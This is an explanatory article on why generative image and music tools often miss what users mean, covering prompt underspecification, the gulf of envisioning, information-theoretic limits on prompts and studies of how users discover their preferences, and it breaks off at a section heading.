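# Intent fidelity in generative media tools: why users cannot say what they mean, and how to measure and narrow the gap

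## How a request becomes a picture, and where the meaning is lost

Generative media tools make pictures, video or music from a description in ordinary language, called a prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. The results usually look finished, but they match what the person wanted less reliably, partly because of the software and partly because of the person.

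Suppose a volunteer who runs a hiking club needs an icon for the club's phone app. The club is for beginners, many of them with small children, and the walks are mostly flat. The volunteer has no picture in mind yet, but wants something friendly that people will spot on a crowded screen. The volunteer types "an app icon for a hiking club". A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, may expand those seven words into a paragraph about a mountain at sunrise, flat colours and rounded corners, which the volunteer may never see. The generator works from that paragraph and produces a jagged white peak with a climber near the top, crisp and well composed. The volunteer thinks it's handsome, but perhaps not quite right, and either types something else or gives up and uses it.

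The volunteer's intent is everything they want from the icon, including wants they haven't stated or even formed yet, and the seven-word request contained very little of it.

### What the model does with the words

Developers train a text-to-image model on a huge number of captioned pictures. In the best-known method, diffusion, they add random noise to each picture and train the model to estimate what noise to remove, using the caption as a clue. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, the prompt steers the result towards pictures that had similar captions in training, so "hiking" and "icon" gradually turn the noise into a mountain with rounded corners.

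The starting noise comes from a random number generator, which is set by a number called the seed. The same model, settings, prompt and seed produce the same picture, or almost the same one. Changing only the seed changes the noise and therefore the picture, so the peak might move to the left or the climber might become a pair of boots. Other models, called autoregressive, build a picture piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from the likely continuations, and the seed fixes those choices. Companies don't always disclose which method their tools use. OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

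A prompt defines a range of possible pictures, some likelier than others, and the seed determines which one is produced. Adding detail to the prompt narrows the range but in practice never reduces it to one picture. A single bad icon is therefore weak evidence of a bad prompt, since it may be an unlucky draw from a good one, and the volunteer can't tell which by looking at it.

### How the tools have changed

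In its basic form, Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used model from October 2022, took a text prompt and returned a picture. If the picture was wrong, the user rewrote the prompt and tried again, and usually lost whatever had been right about the last attempt.

Current tools do much more processing between the words and the picture. Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a "thinking" mode that reasons and searches the web before it draws and can return several images for one request. OpenAI limited that mode to paying subscribers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*.

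Users can also edit by conversation. The volunteer can now keep the icon and ask for the climber to become a family. The model then has to leave everything else alone, which older tools did badly. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's September model as better at changing only what the user asked for and at keeping earlier changes over many turns. The announcement gives no rate of unwanted changes, so it is hard to say how common they still are. *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (Axios, 2026) reports that, in early testing, people and pets kept their likeness much better than before. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google's latest model is also less prone to making edits nobody requested.

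Some systems go further and place an agent in front of the generator: a language model that uses tools to carry out a series of steps on its own. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, built one for requests about things too new for the generator's training data, such as a newly launched soft-drink bottle. The agent reads reports and official releases until it has identified the bottle's distinguishing marks (a black cap, an updated label). It then searches for photographs, discards those that show a different version, and crops the right bottle out of a product line-up. If no photograph passes the check, it searches again. The generator then makes the image from the agent's reworded prompt and chosen reference pictures.

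The user's only input is the first prompt. This kind of agent could find the club's logo or a photograph of the hill where its members meet, but it couldn't look up that the volunteer wants nervous beginners to feel welcome unless someone has posted that online.

Two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, too close to separate, top the *Text to Image Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. OpenAI's older GPT Image 2 is next, followed by Grok Imagine Image 2.0 from SpaceXAI, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Meta's Muse Image. The newest entries on the list date from September 2026. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and in mid-November Google began moving its Google Pics app to Nano Banana 2.1. For other media, Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page lists Veo, which makes video with sound, and Lyria, which makes music. Google also offers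 developers Gemini Omni Flash for short videos, according to Business Today's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite with 4 second AI image generation* (2026). Most controlled research on whether users get what they mean has used still images.

The ranking comes from blind votes between pictures, as Artificial Analysis explains, and it shows how much the pictures have improved. The top model has 1195 points, and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's model of September 2023, has 776. Under the standard Elo formula, borrowed from chess, voters would prefer the newer model's picture about eleven times in twelve. But the votes measure only which picture people liked better, not whether either one was the icon the volunteer wanted.

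### Four places where intent can go missing

Intent can be lost when the user forms a goal, when they put it into words, when the model turns those words into a picture, and when the user judges the result.

The volunteer's goal, "something friendly", was too vague for any picture to match or fail to match until the volunteer had worked out more of it. Makers of these tools tend to write as if users have already done that work. OpenAI, for example, promotes its sketching feature as a way to get an image "closer to what you have in mind". That is a fair promise to people who already have something in mind, but others will find out what they want only by seeing results.

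More is lost in the wording. The volunteer knew about the beginners, the children and the flat walks but didn't mention them in the request. The model still had to draw some kind of terrain and some kind of person, because a picture can't leave such things blank. Researchers call this underspecification, and it is normal even in requests that work. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the software developer Willison (2026) gave OpenAI's model a line chart about coding agents and asked it to "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". The model drew the raccoon with glasses, a white lab coat, a clipboard, a mug with the OpenAI logo, and three books titled "AI Agents", "Software Engineering" and "Productivity". Willison's request neither asked for these details nor ruled them out. The lab coat is a reasonable guess from "scientist", and the book titles presumably came from the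 subject of the chart.

When the tool rewrites the prompt, it makes some of these choices before the generator makes the rest. The Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, which covers a 2025 tool, warns that ChatGPT is more likely to alter a prompt that lacks description, so users who write the least are more likely to have words added that they didn't choose. Developers, at least, have a way to see the rewrite, because the image record in OpenAI's *Images* reference has a field for the revised prompt.

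Rendering is the model's own part. Here the words are clear and the picture gets them wrong. This happens much less than it did, but OpenAI itself listed weak spots for Images 2.0, which eWeek relays: origami instructions, Rubik's Cubes, surfaces at an angle or in reverse, and diagrams whose arrows must point at the right part. A hiking icon is well within reach of such a model. An exact trail map with labelled junctions may not be. (Researchers separate what a model cannot make at all, the producibility gap, from what it could make if only the user could get it there, the steerability gap.)

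The last loss happens when the user judges the picture. The volunteer may view the icon at a large size on a laptop and like the climber, without realizing that it will be a speck on a phone. Or the volunteer may sense that something is wrong, be unable to name it, and accept the picture because it looks professional. Users can also reject a picture that would have worked well.

These losses are hard to tell apart from outside. Someone who sees only the seven words and the jagged peak can't know whether the volunteer had no goal, had one and didn't state it, or will be delighted with the picture. But the losses need different remedies. A better renderer won't help a person who hasn't decided what they want, and if the model can't draw what someone asks for, writing a longer prompt won't fix that.

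### The gulf of envisioning

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of the user's side of this. It starts from an older model by the design researcher Donald Norman, who split any use of a machine into seven stages: set a goal, form an intention, specify the actions, carry them out, perceive what the machine did, interpret it, and evaluate it against the goal. Trouble in the middle stages is called the gulf of execution (how do I make it do this?), and trouble in the last stages is called the gulf of evaluation (what has it done?).

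Designers of ordinary software could mostly ignore the second stage. Someone who clicks a Bold button has an intention, but nobody needs to ask how they arrived at it, because the designer has already matched the button to it. A prompt box has no buttons. In it, as Subramonyam and colleagues put it, "intentions are the actions", so a user who has only a goal has nothing precise to type. Their example is a retirement toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" states a goal. An intention would add that Taylor is a best friend, that the toast should run about five minutes, that it needs a humorous twist, and that it should end with good wishes for the golf course. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between what the user starts out with and a prompt that foresees what the model can do with it. It has three parts, which look like this for the hiking club:

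- The capability gap is not knowing what the model can do or how to set it a task it can carry out. The volunteer doesn't realise that the tool can work from a photograph of last month's walk, and so never supplies one.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to tell the model what one wants. The volunteer tries "cute" to get "friendly" and receives a cartoon bear.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what output to expect, and so having nothing to judge it by. The volunteer can't say whether the peak is good or whether the tool could do better.

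The original definition of the capability gap is a little narrower than the usual summary. It mainly describes people's inability to specify how a task should be done. Anyone can ask for two pages to be cut to one, but few could say beforehand which points to keep and which nuances to drop.

The intentionality gap is easy to confuse with Norman's gulf of evaluation. Clearer feedback from a tool narrows the gulf of evaluation, but it wouldn't help the volunteer, who can see the icon but has no standard to judge it by. A person who draws an icon by hand develops that standard by deciding what belongs at each stroke, and going straight from goal to finished picture skips those decisions.

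Subramonyam and colleagues accept that retrying until the result comes out right often works, and that a bare goal is enough when any satisfactory answer will do. But they worry about fixation, where people get attached to the first solution they see and polish it. People with the vaguest intentions may be the most prone to this. The volunteer might spend an hour improving the mountain without wondering whether the icon should have a mountain.

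The paper's account is theoretical. It draws on cognitive science and a look at existing tools, and its subject is language models, mainly for writing. Applying it to pictures is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since image tools also take free-form instructions and give varying results. Retrying is quicker with pictures, because a picture takes a second to look at and a draft takes minutes to read. But writing the prompt is harder, because the user has to describe shapes and colours in words, whereas a text such as a toast is already made of words. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still treat the gulf as a core design problem and hold that users consistently leave out needed detail. The work they cite for that habit dates from 2023, so it can't show how people fare with the tools of late 2026.

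### A good picture of the wrong thing

People call a generated picture "good" in three senses that are easy to confuse. Visual quality is how sharp, coherent and well composed the picture is, regardless of the prompt or the user's intent. Prompt adherence is how well the picture matches the prompt. Intent fidelity is how closely the picture matches what the user wanted, whatever the prompt said.

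Suppose the volunteer tries again with "app icon for a hiking club, a mountain and a hiker, green and white, no text". The tool returns a clean green and white icon with a mountain, a hiker and no text. It would do well in a blind vote, and someone checking it against the prompt would find that it matched each phrase. But the hiker is alone on a narrow ridge with an ice axe, and a parent with a toddler would conclude that the club isn't for them. The picture passes on quality and adherence but fails on intent fidelity. Reading the prompt more closely would not reveal the failure, because nothing in the picture contradicts the prompt.

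A picture can also score poorly with the checker and still please the user. Suppose the model leaves out the mountain and draws two adults and a child on a low green hill. The checker lowers the score for the missing mountain, but the volunteer is delighted, having typed "mountain" only because hiking icons seem to have one. Prompt adherence can serve as a proxy for intent fidelity only to the extent that the prompt describes what the user wants. Where it doesn't, a judge who sees only the prompt and the picture can't tell whether the volunteer got what they wanted.

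## Sorting what a request leaves unsaid

Suppose four people each type "a logo for a hiking club", and each has a different reason for not mentioning a colour. The first doesn't care. The second trusts the tool to pick a good colour, as they would trust a designer. The third wants green to match their club's leaflets and thinks this is too obvious to mention. The fourth has no opinion until they see an orange logo and realise they strongly dislike the colour.

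The requests are identical in wording, so a tool that reads only the request can't treat them differently. But an orange logo would be fine for the first person, probably suit the second, and fail the third and fourth.

*Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), which argues that ordinary language shouldn't fully replace formal languages such as program code, arranges these cases on a "ladder of specification". The bottom rung is overspecification, where speakers say more than they need to ("a cat, not a dog"). Above it is full specification, where the description settles every relevant detail, as code or exact colour values do. The third rung is pragmatic underspecification, where speakers leave out something they have a preference about and rely on the listener to infer it. The top rung is indifferent underspecification, where any outcome will do.

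Only the first club organiser is on the top rung. The other three are on the pragmatic rung, which covers delegation, clear intentions and latent preferences (which people recognise only when they see the options). The difference matters because there is nothing for a tool to miss on the top rung, while Wagner and colleagues count a miss on the pragmatic rung as a failure.

For the third organiser, who has the green leaflets, orange is a failure even if the tool had no way of knowing about them. Calling it a failure doesn't settle whose fault it was. The fourth organiser's case is also a failure, but a more careful prompt wouldn't have prevented it, and the organiser might never have noticed it if the logo had come out in a tolerable grey. The second organiser's case is harder to judge because they delegated the choice. The tool isn't wrong merely because it chose blue where they might have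 chosen red, but lettering that nobody can read against its background is still a failure, because the organiser was relying on the tool to choose well.

### Telling the omissions apart

Wagner and colleagues say that AI systems should distinguish real indifference from wishes that the system ought to infer, but they offer no test for doing so. Someone who can sit down with a few users could get most of the way in three steps, taking one attribute at a time:

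1. Before showing any pictures, ask an open question, such as "What colour should it be?" A quick, definite answer suggests that the user had a clear wish all along. "I don't mind", "you choose" and "I'm not sure" settle nothing yet, because people use them loosely.
2. Show the undecided users four versions that differ only in colour. Shuffle them and ask again later. A steady choice points to a latent preference. One round isn't enough, since most people will pick something just to be helpful. Someone choosing at random from four will repeat their first choice a quarter of the time, and will make the same choice three times running one time in sixteen.
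3. Show the users who had no steady favourite a version that a competent designer would reject, such as pale yellow lettering on white. Anyone who objects to this one had delegated the choice. Anyone who accepts even this really doesn't care.

The second step can mislead, because seeing the options may create a preference. The procedure is also far too slow for everyday use, since ten attributes would mean a long session for one logo. It belongs in testing, where a builder can learn which attributes people tend to have preferences about.

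In everyday use, clues to what a user cares about are easier to collect but less reliable. A user who changes the colour on the second turn evidently cared about it, but one who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) proposed that systems answer a vague description with a range of images that covers its possible readings. This would help the fourth organiser, who needs something to react to, but the third would get one green logo and several they couldn't use.

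### What guessing costs

Suppose a logo has ten attributes, such as colour, lettering and subject, and each has four options. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one of four options takes two bits. Specifying the whole logo takes 20 bits, and there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible logos. A prompt that fixes three attributes supplies 6 bits and leaves 14 unspecified, so 16,384 logos match the prompt perfectly, and a prompt-adherence score can't distinguish them.

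Suppose the system guesses each of the seven remaining attributes correctly 70% of the time, far better than the 25% expected by chance. If the guesses are independent, it gets all seven right about 8% of the time (0.7⁷). On average it gets about five right, so the typical result looks promising but is wrong in two places.

Sorting the omissions by whether the user cares about them changes this figure a lot. If the user is indifferent to four of the seven attributes, only three guesses matter, and the chance of a fully satisfactory logo rises to 34%. If the user cares about all seven, the system must guess each one correctly about 91% of the time to have an even chance of getting them all right.

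Real guesses aren't independent, either. A model that treats "hiking" as mountaineering will get the terrain, the figure and the mood wrong together. With the same 70% average, clustered errors produce more logos that are entirely right and more that are entirely wrong.

The 14 bits are an upper limit, calculated as if every option were equally likely. If 70% of hiking clubs want the same option for an attribute and the rest split evenly over the other three, the uncertainty is about 1.4 bits per attribute instead of 2, and about 9.5 bits for all seven. Knowing what people usually want therefore reduces how much a request has to specify.

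In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) report a test that gives a much lower figure than 70%. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite what was left as an ordinary request. An assistant then had to write the full image description. Without asking any questions, it recovered 14.8% of the hidden details.

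The test is harsh because the assistant was a small model and some details of a particular photograph, such as which side the cat is on, are impossible to infer. The procedure also hid important details more often than trivial ones, but Pranav M R and colleagues point out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. Those details should be easier to guess. For a conventional logo, the true rate is probably well above 15%, though whether it reaches 70% is an open question.

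Text models have done better on a different kind of omission. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and left some out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather in a travel-advice task.

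These correct guesses did not always last through a model update. Large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After one update, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim when the prompt hadn't asked for it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably guess better, but builders still have no guarantee that an unwritten default will survive the next release. Yang and colleagues also found that writing everything down didn't solve the problem, because accuracy could fall by 19% as the list of requirements grew.

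### How much the words can carry

Guessing is necessary because the words don't contain the whole picture. Wagner and colleagues describe the route from wish to result as a chain with four links. Y is the output the user envisions, T is the task (which amounts to the set of outputs the user would accept), U is the wording, and Ŷ is what the model produces:

Y → T → U → Ŷ

Each link depends only on the one before it. For any such chain a standard result called the data processing inequality holds:

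I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which output the user envisions, and I(Y; U) is how much of that uncertainty the wording removes. Processing the prompt can lose information about what the user wants but can't add any. If all 1,048,576 logos are equally likely and the prompt fixes three attributes, the result can carry at most 6 bits about the intended logo, however good the model is.

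A model that has learned that hiking clubs like green is still subject to this limit; its knowledge just makes H(Y) smaller to begin with. The chain assumes that the wording is the only route from the user to the result. An uploaded photograph, a saved profile or a web search that turns up the club's green leaflet gets around the limit by adding information that the prompt lacked. The inequality therefore limits a whole tool only if the tool receives no information about the request beyond the prompt.

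Specifying even a small picture completely could take a prompt about as long as a novel. Wagner and colleagues calculate this for an image of 250 by 250 pixels. Its 62,500 pixels each have three colour values of 8 bits, which makes 1.5 million bits in total. Each character from a 32-character alphabet can carry at most 5 bits, so telling every possible picture of that size apart would take at least 300,000 characters. Pranav M R and colleagues make a similar point with Jorge Luis Borges's story about mapmakers whose perfectly accurate map has to be as large as the empire.

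The arithmetic is right, but it counts every possible picture, and nearly all of those look like the static on an untuned television, which hardly any user wants. Wagner and colleagues concede that the pictures people want are a smaller set but don't estimate how much smaller. Research on image compression gives an idea. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (2024) introduced a system that stores a picture as 32 codes. According to a comparison in *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026), each code is one of 4,096, so a 256 by 256 picture takes up 384 bits, compared with almost 1.6 million in raw form. The rebuilt picture is only a rough likeness. The 2026 paper's own system gets much closer to the original with 4,608 bits.

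At 5 bits a character, 4,608 bits would fit into about 920 characters, which is a long paragraph. An English description would have to be longer, because English carries far fewer bits per character and has no words for what the codes stand for. The codes work only because the decoder has already learned what photographs look like, but an image generator has learned that too. So a user who wants a close likeness and doesn't need every pixel to match needs to say less than a novel's worth.

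### The specificity crossover

Even if words could in principle describe an output fully, they may be the wrong way to specify it. Wagner and colleagues prove a "specificity crossover theorem," which compares describing an output in words with specifying it directly in a formal language. "Formal language" here includes the output's own format, such as the pixel values of an image.

Describing costs at least σ + Δ bits. The first term, σ, is the task specificity: how much information about the envisioned output the result must carry to be acceptable. It is zero if anything will do and H(Y) if only the exact output will. The second term, Δ, is the translation gap, the extra length that comes from using a general-purpose language for a specialised subject. (Their example is bananas. In pictures they are nearly always yellow, but people rarely say "yellow banana", so the statistics of language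 don't match the statistics of pictures.) Direct specification costs H(Y) + R bits whatever the task, where R is the redundancy of the format, the bits it wastes. Setting the two costs equal gives the crossover:

σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ

When a task's specificity reaches σ*, words can't be the shorter way. Below σ*, they may be.

For the logo, imagine a form with ten boxes and four choices in each. Filling it in takes 20 bits, with none wasted. If the translation gap is 6 bits, the crossover comes at 14 bits, or seven attributes. A user who needs to specify seven or more attributes does at least as well with the form, while one who cares only about the colour can probably just say so.

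The theorem has a flaw at the lower end, because it adds the whole translation gap to every description, even a partial one. If the gap for the logo were 20 bits, the formula would put the crossover at zero, so words could never beat the form, even for a user who would accept any logo. But that user could say nothing and be satisfied. The gap measures the extra bits needed to describe a complete output, so describing a third of the output should take roughly a third of those extra bits.

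If the overhead does grow in proportion, the crossover becomes H(Y) × (H(Y) + R) / (H(Y) + Δ). In the 20-bit example that is 10 bits, or five attributes, instead of none. The corrected formula still has a crossover, but words remain worthwhile for more demanding tasks than the original formula suggests.

Both versions also depend on the format wasting fewer bits than the translation gap adds (R < Δ). Otherwise the crossover lies at or beyond full specification. Wagner and colleagues state this condition and expect it to hold, based on the intuition that specialised languages suit their subjects better than ordinary language. Their clearest example is an image of pure noise, which has no redundancy but is not something users would want to make.

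Ordinary picture files waste many bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that a language model trained mainly on text compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, while the common PNG format compressed them to 58.5%. If those proportions held for the 250 by 250 picture, a PNG file would waste at least 226,000 bits, and the theorem would favour the file only if the translation gap were larger than that. The gap may be that large, but Wagner and colleagues don't measure it.

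Length is also a poor measure of effort, since few people can draw and nobody types in pixel values by hand. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that learning a formal language takes effort, which may raise the crossover, and that repeated attempts lower the crossover by making the verbal route longer. They support their account by citing the prompt histories of Midjourney users, whose prompts grew longer over successive attempts.

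The remaining evidence supports a believable direction but gives no reliable estimate of the effect's size. The more exactly someone needs one particular output, the more sense it makes to work on it directly rather than describe it. Most requests have some parts that must be exact and others that can be looser, so Wagner and colleagues recommend tools that combine description with direct control, such as words for the general idea and a sketch for the layout.

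### Words and notes

The theorem applies more convincingly to music than to pictures. "Relaxing piano music" is a good request for someone who would be happy with any of a thousand pieces. But words are impractical for someone with a particular tune in mind. "Middle C for one beat, then the E above it for half a beat" covers only two notes, which a score records with two marks. Wagner and colleagues make the same comparison with MIDI, a format that stores which notes to play and when. Notation and MIDI are far more compact than a sound recording, so the condition that the format wastes little is more plausible for music. But they also leave things out; a score, for example, records little about the grain of a singer's voice.

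People who write music prompts leave out much of what listeners notice. Park and Arthur (2026), in *From Prompting to Describing*, took 200 real prompts for the music generator Udio and asked listeners to describe the resulting clips. Words for genre made up 39% of the prompts but 15% of the English-speaking listeners' descriptions, which had more words for instruments, mood and musical structure. Story words made up 45% of the text in the quarter of prompts least like the listeners' descriptions, against 17% in the quarter that matched best. Park and Arthur suggest that a scene or a character may leave no trace in the sound. The listeners hadn't written the prompts, so the study can't show whether the prompt writers were disappointed.

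*MIRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 requests based on real ones from a music platform. It scores each request's stated requirements separately from the musical traits that the request only implies, for instance by mentioning an artist or an occasion. This covers the organiser with the green leaflets, whose wish seemed too obvious to mention. The benchmark can't cover latent preferences, because a language model drafted the implied traits and music experts revised them, and nobody asked the people who made the requests.

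### Leaving things out on purpose

The ladder assumes that people who keep quiet about a wish expect the listener to infer it. They may instead know that the tool will probably miss it and decide that mentioning it isn't worth the trouble. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives the example of someone who would slightly prefer one kind of tree in a picture but doesn't think it's worth the time to say so.

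*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this mathematically. Each user's preference, such as how playful a logo should be, is a point on a line. Preferences follow a bell curve, which the AI is given. If a user tells the AI nothing, it returns the average. Users can also send a message about their preference, with more precise messages taking more effort. The AI then returns a blend of the message and the average, giving more weight to more precise messages. Users choose the precision that minimises the squared distance between what they want and what they get, plus λ times the information they send, where λ is the effort per unit of information. They can also do the job themselves, which gives a perfect match for a fixed amount of effort.

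Users with common tastes say nothing and accept the default, those with more unusual tastes explain what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes do without the AI. When λ, the effort of communicating, is at least as large as the variance of preferences, σ², users accept the default if their preferences are within √(σ²/2 + λ/4) of the average. With both set to 1, that is 0.87 standard deviations, which includes about 61% of users. If communicating takes four times as much effort, about 78% accept the default.

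People whose taste is somewhat unusual, but not unusual enough to make them reject the default, get the worst matches. Someone who wants a very odd logo will describe it at length or draw it, and so gets closer to what they want than someone who wanted a slightly more playful logo but didn't ask for it. A builder who looks only at complaints and long prompts will miss this second user. Tools could serve them better by improving their guesses and by offering an easier way to ask for "a bit more playful", such as a slider.

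The model has one dimension of taste and assumes that users know exactly what they want and what the default will be. It therefore describes the organiser who wants green much better than the one who discovers that they dislike orange. It is also purely theoretical, with no data on what users of image tools do.

It also finds that if everybody uses the AI, their outputs vary less than their preferences, and the difference grows as communicating those preferences takes more effort. This happens even when users make no mistakes and the AI has no bias, because many people each sensibly decide that the default will do. Castro and colleagues think image generation is especially prone to this, since making a picture without AI is so much work.

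The effect can reinforce itself if developers train each new model on the previous one's outputs. The default then becomes harder to steer away from, so fewer people try. If everyone has to use the AI and there is a limit to how unusual anyone's taste can be, all outputs eventually become identical. If people can still do the work themselves, some variety always remains, because those with unusual tastes stop using the AI and add their own work to the training data.

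Fresh human work in the training data also helps keep outputs varied, but how much depends heavily on whose work it is. In one simulation, where preferences had a variance of 1, adding work from the 1% of people with the most unusual tastes kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, compared with 0.05 when the work came from the half of the population nearest the average.

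## Finding out whether the user has a settled goal

People with a clear preference may not state it because doing so takes effort. The hiking-club volunteer who wants "something friendly" has a different problem. If the tool asked "friendly in what way?", they would not have an answer yet. The ladder of specification sorts what speakers leave out, so it doesn't really apply to a detail the volunteer hasn't decided.

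Other people can't answer the same question even though they know what they want. They could pick the right icon out of a hundred but can't describe it. They need a better way to express it, whereas the volunteer needs to look at some pictures first.

### Knowing without being able to say

In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how. Polanyi's example of faces is closer to image generation. We recognise a friend at a glance, yet any description we could give would fit millions of other people. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Even when shown photographs of a suspected accomplice, the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated, and he recognised the man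 only from a film of him walking.

So a vague prompt isn't evidence of a vague goal. A user may describe an icon badly and still recognize the right one immediately. But Polanyi's examples are faces and skills that people have already learned, so we can't infer from them whether the volunteer has an icon in mind.

Describing something may make it harder to recognise. In a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people who wrote a description of a bank robber they had seen on video were about 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up than people who did an unrelated writing task. The effect, called verbal overshadowing, became standard textbook material, though Schooler (2014) acknowledges that it was sometimes hard to replicate.

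In *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014), 31 laboratories repeated the experiment. By mistake, the protocol put a 20-minute crossword after the description instead of before it, and describers were only 4% less likely to pick the robber. When 22 of the laboratories repeated it in the original order, with the line-up straight after the description, describers were 16% less likely to pick him. The effect is real, but it is smaller than first reported and depends on timing.

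The timing matters for image tools because people usually judge a picture soon after writing the prompt. Someone who spends five minutes wording a prompt might blur their mental picture just before comparing the result with it. However, these experiments didn't involve prompting, and remembering a face seen once in a 44-second video may differ from imagining a picture to create. The finding still justifies letting users choose between pictures before asking them to explain what they want, as a simple precaution.

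### Wants that form along the way

The design theorist Donald Schön studied people who find out what they want by working on it. Schön (1992), in *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation*, describes a cycle of "seeing-moving-seeing", in which designers look at a drawing, change it, and look again at the result. Schön and Wiggins, in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, illustrate the cycle with a first-year architecture project and argue that designers construct meaning as well as take in information when they look. Schön sums this up in *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (Bennett, 1996): "there is no direct path between the designer's intention and the outcome". If the volunteer were sketching by hand, they might draw a winding path, notice that it resembles a smile, and decide that the icon should be a smile. They could not have named that goal if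 asked at the outset.

This account is based on watching designers draw, and it doesn't measure how often goals change or by how much. A generator makes dozens of choices at once for the volunteer, who may therefore learn less from each picture than a designer learns from each line, though the pictures come much faster.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic went further and questioned whether people have a preference at all before someone asks for it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts an experiment they ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with pairs of bets like this one:

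- The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. It is hard to say which bet these people really preferred.

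One explanation is that naming a price in money draws attention to the money at stake. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Several economists tried to eliminate the effect by raising the stakes and using bets of unequal value, but it persisted. It finally disappeared in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

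Choosing between gambles differs from choosing between pictures, and the volunteer may consistently prefer a family on a hill to a climber on a precipice. The lesson for image tools is that a star rating, a choice between two pictures and a written request for changes may give three different answers, and a builder who collects only one of them can mistake it for a fixed fact about the user.

### Artists and designers at work

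Studies of people using image tools mostly fit Schön's account, though they are small. In *PromptMap*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) watched six frequent users, four of them professional artists, spend 25 minutes on a task of their own choosing. They usually began with a loose idea, such as an abstract concept, and refined it as they saw the images, often returning to an earlier attempt and branching off from it. Guo and colleagues contrast this with production work, where users have a clear target image before they start. The same artist presumably does both, so whether the goal is settled depends on the job, and a tool shouldn't store it as a trait of the user.

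In *When Designers Sweat* (Cavallin and Spagnol, 2026), 16 professional designers had an hour to design a hand-held kitchen blender with their usual AI tools. The brief left out the brand and the customer so that the designers had to set their own constraints. Some worked fluidly, some ran into repeated trouble and some adapted as they went. Difficulties in communicating with the tools correlated with the quality of the final design, but the correlation can't show whether poor communication affected the design or an unclear idea caused both. Users of Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, a system that asks people questions about what they want, reported discovering preferences while using it.

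People who are exploring may not want to be taught. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight artists and hobbyists, most of whom preferred to experiment. They then had 17 others try image tasks with and without a simple explanation of how the tool works. Sixteen said the explanation helped them understand how text becomes a picture, and average satisfaction was higher with it (3.91 out of 5, versus 3.36 without). Four still resisted it, including one who said of creative work, "Most of the time, I don't really like to be guided."

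In a survey of 159 artists and hobbyists by Liu and colleagues, 52.8% preferred to learn from third-party tutorials, such as YouTube videos, and 29.6% by experimenting. This is evidence against the paper's conclusion that many creatives still prefer experimenting. The guidance also concerned how the tool works, so someone who refuses a lesson on prompts might still welcome help in deciding what to make.

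Experimenting can also lead to the fixation that Subramonyam and colleagues worried about. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a street scene to feel "more lively". The model changes the time of day, and the user accepts this as roughly right without ever considering adding a few groups of people.

Wen and colleagues' remedy is a system called HAICo, which shows a grid of distinct ideas before it makes a full picture and offers several interpretations of each requested change. They had 24 people make posters with both HAICo and ChatGPT. On average, participants explored more distinct ideas with HAICo (2.88 vs. 2.04) and requested fewer changes per idea (1.56 vs. 2.94). Raters judged the HAICo posters more novel but no more useful.

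That is consistent with less fixation, but the study didn't measure fixation. Nine participants complained that ChatGPT's single thread made it awkward to go back, which may be why people tried fewer ideas in it. None of the participants had formal training in art or design, and 21 came from computing. Five participants said ChatGPT was still useful when they already knew what they wanted.

### A goal as a tree

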